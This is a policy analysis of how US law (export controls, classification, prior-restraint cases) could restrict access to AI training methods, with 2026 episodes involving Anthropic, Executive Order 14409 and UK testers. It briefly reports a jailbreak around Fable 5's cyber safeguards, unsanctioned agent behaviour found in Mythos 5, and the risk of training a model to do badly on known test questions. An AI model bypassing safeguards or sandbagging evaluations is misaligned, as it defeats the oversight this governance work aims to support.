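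Export law applies to inspections through the deemed-export rule, which could have kept the Brazilian engineer from reading Larch's reward file. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the definition of an export already included conversations with foreign nationals and visual inspections in the 1990s. Under the current rules, whether a foreign inspector needs a license depends on the inspector's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

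Two exclusions keep the regulations from covering ordinary science. The regulations don't apply to unclassified technology once someone has published it, for example by posting it openly online or presenting it at a conference anyone may attend. They also don't apply to the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions on doing so. A university group that planned to publish the same technique could therefore discuss it with a foreign student. Larch could not use the research exclusion while it kept the technique for itself.

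Publishing a technique generally frees it from export control, whereas publishing classified information does not declassify it. If Larch released its technique to everyone, the government would have to find another law to stop the release. A company that relies on secrecy for its commercial advantage is unlikely to publish just to help an inspector. But export control doesn't turn a method into a state secret, because two American citizens can discuss Larch's technique as freely as Larch allows, and either can publish it with Larch's consent.

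### When can a court stop publication?

A classification marking does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing a document. The Pentagon Papers, a Defense Department study of the Vietnam War, were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them in 1971. The government still had to ask the courts to stop the paper from printing them, and the Supreme Court refused. Courts presume that a government ban imposed before publication, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

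The government won a similar case in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article Howard Morland had written from interviews and public sources. The government argued that public information can become secret when someone combines it in a way that reveals something new.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren found that the disputed article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. Zhang and Henderson describe the article as explaining how to build a hydrogen bomb, but Warren thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need heavy industry and a corps of capable scientists. He worried that it might let a medium-sized country move faster and avoid blind alleys. He did not accept that the knowledge was easy to get, because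 only five countries had the weapon by then, which he reckoned was 26 years after the first American test.

The judge reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage a cherished freedom, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly letting it publish might help to cause a nuclear war. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose release the government had not shown to threaten much beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference", he wrote, was that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data. His order covered only the technical portions, because he saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

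No higher court reviewed his reasoning. According to Mark and Scher, the government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter on how the bomb worked. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article that November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

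Warren's opinion would be very useful to someone who wanted to restrain publication of a training method. He accepted that saving a rival time could be a serious harm, which is also Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down AI laboratories. The analogy is weaker because Warren was weighing thermonuclear war and had a statute that named the subject. His point about public debate also applies less well to a tool-only rule. People could discuss disarmament without knowing how a bomb's parts fit together, but the reward code may be the main evidence that a developer broke the rule.

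### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein's case involved something much closer to a training technique. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, under four printed pages of source code, and English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them, officials said he needed one for all three. They said the paper was exempt only after he sued.

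A district judge held in 1996 that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the judge ruled the same way on the new rules. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her.

The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the government could not treat it as mere machinery. The licensing system failed for procedural reasons. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral, and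 applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

The majority called its holding narrow and wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was mainly a tool and exporting it was more like conduct than speech. Other courts have also given weight to what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. In 2008 an Arizona court upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech.

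On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) by a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the larger group never decided the constitutional question. Other judges may find the panel's opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

Like Snuffle, Larch's reward code is short, readable and useful for explaining an idea to other specialists. But Bernstein needed a license to share his work with other scientists because the export rules' exclusions for published material and fundamental research did not apply to encryption software at the time. Those exclusions now cover unclassified training methods. An AI researcher would have a case like Bernstein's if the government removed them or required a license before publication.

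### Would classifying AI research be a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though courts might give commercial work less protection. They think it also protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. A classification scheme that forbade researchers to publish would therefore be a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban on speech before it occurs. Licensing of model releases would be an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts accept more readily if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly and allow judicial review.

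An outright ban would survive in court only if the government proved that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could prove this for AI research, and they advise lawmakers to write any scheme so that it can meet the test. Everyone knew what the bomb could do when officials defended nuclear secrecy, but as of September 2025 there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. A judge would consider the evidence available at the time of the case, so their doubt could quickly become outdated.

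Their account of the case law contains two mistakes. They describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, but it was an encryption method. They also say the government withdrew the Bernstein case before it could reach the Supreme Court, but it was the Ninth Circuit that withdrew the opinion. Neither affects their conclusion that the opinion is not binding.

A third, more important mistake is Mark and Scher's claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat compiled object code as speech. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because the case did not involve any. Mark and Scher use the claim to argue that model weights, which people can't read either, are unprotected. Comparing weights to object code may still be sensible, but the opinion does not support their conclusion about either.

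They also attribute the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test to the Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. As the Ninth Circuit's opinion shows, the words come from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which only Justice White joined. Warren also called it a test set out by two Justices. Justice Brennan would have required proof of something like an immediate danger to a troopship at sea. The presumption against prior restraints is solid, but a court asked to restrain an AI paper would therefore have some room to decide how much the government must prove.

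These limits may not help an inspector much, because the First Amendment protects people who have information and want to publish it, and an inspector of secret training usually has none yet. Larch would have no reason to sue if it wanted its technique kept secret. The likely challengers are academics who discover the same technique, or employees who want to expose a breach.

An inspector who got access would probably have signed a nondisclosure agreement first, and courts enforce those. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held a former CIA officer to his promise to submit his writing for review, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information.

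Punishing someone after publication raises different questions from banning publication in advance, but it has practical limits too. A trial can reveal more of the secret, and Mark and Scher report that officials often handle leaks through internal discipline for this reason.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher's other main conclusion is that existing law gives no agency "standing authority" to classify AI research in general. They rely on the Major Questions Doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

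Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act the likeliest substitute for a new law. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 executive order on AI, which nobody had challenged in court before President Trump revoked it. The Act exists to secure supplies for national defense, so a president might use it to direct cloud computing to approved customers or to demand information about large training runs, but it is a poor basis for forbidding researchers to publish. Mark and Scher leave open the possibility that emergency powers would cover a true emergency.

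Their claim is right for private research inside the United States, though the four powers create some exceptions. A government contract can bring a company's work under the classification order, and a patent application can bring it under the Invention Secrecy Act. Export controls can cover transfers to foreigners without a new statute, because Congress has already told the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies. But officials cannot forbid Americans who have neither a contract nor a patent application from telling one another how they train models.

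A new statute would answer the objection about authority, and Warren's emphasis on the Atomic Energy Act suggests that it would also strengthen the government's position in a First Amendment case. Mark and Scher propose modeling a statute on the Act, so that certain AI research would be secret from the moment of discovery. They admit that enforcement would be much harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare materials, while people can share AI research, and sometimes do it, on personal computers.

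They also want Congress to speed up rulemaking. An ordinary rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and up to another 90 days in final review. The steps they list for getting permission to send companies a new set of official questions take 208 days, plus 60 for the budget office's review. An exemption for military or foreign affairs might let an agency skip public comment.

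Congress could use the same statute to require developers to show secret methods to cleared inspectors, and to let officials release enough information to verify an agreement, as the Atomic Energy Act does for arms control. Mark and Scher don't discuss a tool-only rule. A statute modeled only on the Act's secrecy provisions would give inspectors no access to the methods.

### Larch's technique under the four powers

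If Larch has no government contract, only export control automatically applies to its unpublished technique. A contract makes the biggest difference under the classification order.

| Law | Who decides | Larch has no government contract | The Defense Department pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | An official with authority to classify | The order does not cover the technique, though an agency might classify its own inspectors' report | The agency can classify the technique. If Larch invented it earlier with its own money, the agency may be able to classify only its military use |
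| Atomic Energy Act | Congress defined the category, and the Department of Energy decides what to release | The Act does not cover the technique, but covers any nuclear-weapon data in the tasks or transcripts and possibly in the weights | The same rules apply, because the contract is irrelevant |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent commissioner, acting on the defense agencies' opinion | The Act applies only if Larch seeks a patent and an agency objects to publication | The same, except that an agency with a property interest in the invention can ask for the order directly |
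| Export Control Reform Act | BIS | The technique is probably EAR99, so most foreign inspectors need no license unless BIS lists it or writes to Larch. Publication generally ends the control | If the technique stays unclassified, the same rules apply, unless its military design brings in the State Department's stricter system. Contract limits on publication rule out the research exclusion |

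## What have governments done so far?

As of early December 2026, no government had publicly classified a private laboratory's training method or required a named laboratory to get a license to share one. American officials have instead issued a rule restricting the export of model weights, limited foreigners' access to two finished models, and restricted what the public can know about how the government tests new models. Only the restriction on testing information remains in effect, because exporters never had to comply with the rule on weights and the limits on access lasted 18 days. Apart from one Chinese rule, broad restrictions on training methods have remained proposals.

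Secret restrictions may still exist. An agency can keep a classification decision secret, and BIS can restrict a single company by confidential letter. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic became public because the company had to switch off a very widely used product. If BIS told Larch to stop showing its reward code to foreign engineers, outsiders would probably not notice.

The nearest American precedent is a narrow export control. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a license for exporting software designed to train neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule applied no matter who wrote the software, but it did not cover the know-how behind general-purpose models.

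### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first US export control on the weights of frontier models. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Officials counted later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the total, but not data collection or preparation. They treated computing as a rough proxy for capability and said they would consider better measures as these became available.

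The rule had several exceptions:

- Published weights were free of control. Anyone could also fine-tune a published model without triggering the rule, up to a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ further operations or a quarter of what it would take to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- Closed models weaker than the best published model were exempt too. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no license.
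- Companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license if they met security conditions, though not in China or other countries of concern. Most other applicants faced a presumption of denial.
- Foreign employees of companies based in those places could work with the weights. Larch could therefore have kept a Brazilian engineer on its own payroll.
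- Customers abroad could go on using the most advanced models over the internet.

The BIS rule controlled model weights but not training methods. BIS argued that model designs and supporting code were often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, and that a hostile state that got hold of them would still need either the weights or thousands of advanced chips running for months. Elsewhere in the rule, officials acknowledged that secret algorithmic advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computing. The rule did not protect that advantage, which is the basis of Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy.

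Leaving methods out also weakened the threshold. If Larch had found a technique that cut the computing needed tenfold, it could have matched a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. It could then have exported the weights, and probably the technique, without a license.

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told its staff not to enforce it but had not yet published the formal notice, so the text of the regulations had not changed. A year later, lawyers still described the rule's status differently. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*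 treats the rule as rescinded. In practice, the United States has no working control written specifically for model weights.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered that model to a smaller group.

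On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a license before exporting or transferring its top AI models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

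Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter was slightly narrower, because it did not cover permanent residents. It also did not formally ban anything, since Anthropic could apply for a license.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

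Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. When its staff reviewed a demonstration, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

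Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Opposition grew quickly. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and that the European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate. On June 18, members of the House asked the department to identify its legal authority for the restrictions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

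In another letter, which Axios saw, Lutnick on June 26 let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, 18 days after the first letter and a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that, in return, the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. The negotiation gave Lutnick some influence over Anthropic's later releases, which a license requirement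 for two models would not have done.

The letters dealt only with who could have Anthropic's finished models. The company did not have to disclose its training methods or keep them secret.

### Could Commerce use the same kind of letter for a training method?

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a BIS regulation that lets officials tell a company by letter that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching a foreign military-intelligence service.

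Lawyers found several problems with using these powers to restrict access to a chatbot. The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's restriction covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented, but also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Another problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. *Harvard Law Review* expects Commerce to reply that access lets a rival copy the model's abilities by distillation. It finds that reply weak because the export rules already treat the release of compiled software to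 a foreign person in the United States as uncontrolled, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

The department's procedure was also in dispute. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told a House committee that there was no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

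A training method would avoid some of these problems because it fits export law's definition of technology better than a finished model does. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the item that Anthropic's models were supposed to be the necessary information for. With a training method, the item would be easier to identify, since the method is the information needed to develop the model. Showing the method to a foreign engineer would also be an ordinary deemed export, so no theory about remote access would be needed.

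*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might have avoided export controls because the rules do not cover widely distributed software. Larch could not make that argument about a technique it had kept to itself. The objections about scope and procedure would still apply, and if BIS relied on the same regulation, it would have to connect the technique to a foreign military-intelligence service.

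The June episode shows that Commerce is willing to act against a single company just three days after a release, on a legal theory that many lawyers doubt. A letter about a training method would have a firmer legal basis and attract less attention. It could also exempt approved organizations, as Lutnick did in June, so officials who wanted an inspection to go ahead could include the inspector among them.

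### Secret tests under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a government review of the most capable models before their release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model".

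A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one official both jobs, because nobody outside the process could catch a mistake.

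Participation is formally voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the White House as presenting it as work done "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to the Biden administration's approach. In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. The company agreed but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

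The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will strengthen American cyber defenses, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the bipartisan congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for what it still allows companies to release.

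### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline passed at the start of August, and the White House said it would not publish the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare* on October 13, Conner (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

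There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A published list of test questions would let a developer train its model to do badly on them, and it could tell an adversary which kinds of attack American officials fear most. Semafor also argues that early access gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both offensive and defensive cyber work. Its columnist doubts that the framework contains much worth publishing yet, because nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe. The argument about early access may make outsiders more wary, however, because the NSA conducts its own cyber operations and may have an interest in using the abilities it is supposed to judge.

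In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for a security review before release but rejects most of the secrecy. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, a time limit, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, a way to appeal, and yearly figures on how many models it has examined. By her account, about 100 organizations had access in early August, under unpublished criteria. She also cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI-testing office, to stop publishing its model assessments.

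Her best example comes from older export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that required a license but classified its methods of assessment. Companies knew whether the rule applied to them, and adversaries learned little about the analysis. Officials enforcing a tool-only rule could similarly publish what counts as forbidden agentic training and keep a developer's reward code secret.

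The Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmark classified but have independent experts check it. It proposes using federally funded research centers for this, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The official who set the standard would no longer be the only judge, though the inspectors would come from a small group close to the defense establishment.

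Executive Order 14409 does little to help the government inspect training. The government gets a model to test, not the records of how the developer built it, and the test concerns cyber skills. Larch's accounting agent might run an office alone for a week and still be a poor hacker, and then the review would never cover it. The order matters for a tool-only rule because the US government has now set up a review of frontier models that uses secret standards. An agency that later had to inspect training could easily copy that arrangement.

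### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

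The external auditor is the part of the accord that matters most for inspection, because it would bring an outsider into companies that guard their methods closely. But an auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and Larch could follow all of its procedures and still train a forbidden agent. The accord would help enforce a tool-only rule only if the auditors could also read task environments and reward code, and if the companies had promised in their procedures not to build agents.

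On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence.

The choice of Clayton suggests that the administration regards protecting AI secrets as partly an intelligence problem. The Director of National Intelligence is one of the few officials who can create a special access program under Executive Order 13526. He could use one to restrict access to anything a laboratory developed for the intelligence agencies, but not to a technique that Larch developed with its own money.

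### Bills in Congress

The main proposals in Congress would force developers to disclose more to the government and to auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, and the other analyses above describe these:

| Bill | What it would do | Bearing on training methods |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Requires incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development if it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Auditors and officials could learn more about development |
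| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Requires transparency, independent audits and security tests | Similar |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Officials would need a way to tell whether a company had really paused |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibits models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place | Officials would need to judge what a model in development could do |
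| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote access to controlled items | It would not protect a method, but would give a letter like the one to Anthropic a firmer basis |

The FRONTIER Act is the most relevant to inspection. Its emergency power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the Commerce Secretary could act on a model the public had never seen. To do this, the Secretary would have to know what was happening inside the laboratory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

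Such an audit would come much closer to the training recipe than the NSA's review does. If an AI system is designing new training methods, an auditor has to look at some of them to understand what the system is doing. Congress would then have to decide what the auditor may disclose, because a mandate for audits does not settle that.

Lawmakers have focused on chips in the year-end defense bill. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push, strengthened by a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, to add language from four chip-export bills to it. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Chip controls make it more expensive for a rival to use a training method, but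 they don't keep the method secret or stop anyone from showing it to an inspector.

Congress was still negotiating the defense bill on December 1. Democrats will control both chambers starting in January, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though a Republican president could veto those rules. Congress therefore seems more likely to seriously consider mandatory audits in 2027 than a statute classifying private AI research.

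### China's controls on know-how

China has gone further than the United States in one respect by naming a kind of AI know-how in its export rules. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added several AI entries to their catalogue of technologies that require an export license. The entries included personalized recommendation based on data analysis, speech synthesis and interactive AI interfaces. A July 2025 revision, which mostly concerned battery technology, left them in place.

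The change came while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules, which gave the Chinese government a say over whether a sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. China had thus claimed the power to license a private company's AI technique. But a recommendation system picks videos for a user and does not carry out long tasks, so the entry falls well short of a control on training general agents.

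China also reportedly restricts travel by people who know how its AI models are trained. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and officials can tighten or drop such informal instructions without announcing it.

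Travel limits protect knowledge that file security can't, because they keep researchers from explaining techniques to foreign colleagues in person. They could also keep Chinese experts out of any joint inspection body, even if Beijing never classified any training methods.

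## Which inspectors would be shut out?

Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer can let almost any inspector read its reward code. Export control excludes most foreigners. Classification excludes nearly everyone else, including many American officials, because a federal agency then has to approve each reader.

The table applies each regime to the forty-line reward file of Larch, the fictional developer whose accounting model learned to work without asking for help. For export control, suppose the Commerce Department has put reward code on its control list and requires a license for every foreign destination. For classification, suppose an agency has marked the file Secret. The British scientist and the European official are foreign citizens who work in London and Brussels. The federal official and the state's auditor are US citizens.

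| Inspector | Confidentiality agreement | Export control | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal official with a clearance | Yes, if Larch agrees or a statute compels it. Federal law already punishes officials who leak trade secrets | Yes. Citizens need no license | Only if the agency that controls the file accepts that she needs it |
| US citizen at an independent evaluator | Yes, once he signs | Yes. Citizens need no license | No, unless an agency sponsors him for a clearance and accepts his need to know |
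| Permanent resident at the same evaluator | Yes, once she signs | Yes. The rules treat her like a citizen | Almost never. Ordinary clearances are for citizens |
| State-appointed auditor | Yes, if Larch agrees or state law compels it | Yes, because he is a citizen. His state appointment makes no difference | No, unless a federal agency sponsors him. The state cannot grant access |
| UK AI Security Institute scientist | Yes, if Larch agrees. The institute's testing is voluntary | Only with a license or an exemption for Britain | Only if Washington releases the file to Britain and she holds a suitable British clearance |
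| EU AI Office official | Yes. EU law lets the Commission demand information from companies that sell models in Europe | Only with a license. EU law cannot waive the US requirement | Very unlikely. Washington would have to release the file to the Commission |

A clearance alone does not give a federal official access to a classified file. If she works at the Commerce Department and the file belongs to the Pentagon, the Pentagon decides whether she needs to see it. A regulator can therefore have almost as little access to another department's secrets as a private auditor has.

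Permanent residents lose the most when training methods move from export control to classification. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 limits ordinary eligibility for classified information to US citizens. An agency that badly needs a noncitizen's expertise can give her limited access, but only to information that the government would release to her country of citizenship. An Indian citizen who had lived in Boston for twenty years and knew more about reinforcement learning than anyone else on her team could still see only files that the government would release to India.

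The state's auditor has a slightly better chance of gaining access. Since 2010 federal agencies have had a formal program for sharing classified information with state and local officials, whom they can sponsor for clearances. But the agency chooses whom to sponsor and why, and a state legislature cannot order the Pentagon to admit an auditor.

### What happened to foreign testers in 2026

The June directive against Anthropic was the first large test of a rule based on nationality. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some of the people who created and maintained the models were foreign nationals, so the government had formally barred them from their own work.

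Foreign evaluators who relied on the ordinary service lost access, but so did American ones, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Public accounts do not name a foreign safety institute that had to stop an evaluation midway. The June episode therefore shows that a government can legally cut off foreign testers at a few hours' notice, but it is weaker evidence that the government intended to do so.

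Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company declined to give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) before release but gave it to similar American organizations. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had never before left it out of testing before a launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

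On September 22 OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

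Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* treats Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as compliance with this request. That may be right, but Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" without explaining why.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters got no immediate response from OpenAI, Anthropic or Trump's representatives, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

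Nobody has published an order, and almost everything known about the September request comes from unnamed officials. A customer could sue over the June directive because it was a legal document with a stated effect, but an evaluator has little to challenge when the government informally asks a company not to share something and the company agrees.

The request also concerned finished models, which reveal much less than training methods. AISI belongs to the government of one of America's closest intelligence partners. If the US government wanted to review a model before AISI could test it, it would probably be more cautious about showing AISI the model's training code.

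### Does the secret framework limit sharing with allies?

While the framework for testing frontier models stays unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which inspectors would be shut out. Conner still considered the question open on October 13, two days after the Telegraph's report.

The public evidence suggests that Washington wants to review models first. The June executive order gives the US government its preview before any other trusted partner, and the official who spoke to Politico described American review before foreign access as standing policy. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release is compatible with that policy, since American officials could have reviewed the model before AISI did. A flat ban on sharing with allies would be harder to reconcile with the October reversal.

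Going second still puts a foreign tester at a disadvantage. If US reviewers use most of the time before a launch, AISI may have only days left for long tests, and its findings may come too late to change the release. AISI has already published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, the kind of behavior officials enforcing a tool-only rule would want to know about.

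The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. On that view, a company that wants Washington's approval for its next release has a strong reason to follow a request about foreign testers, even if no rule requires it.

### Laws that call for outside checks

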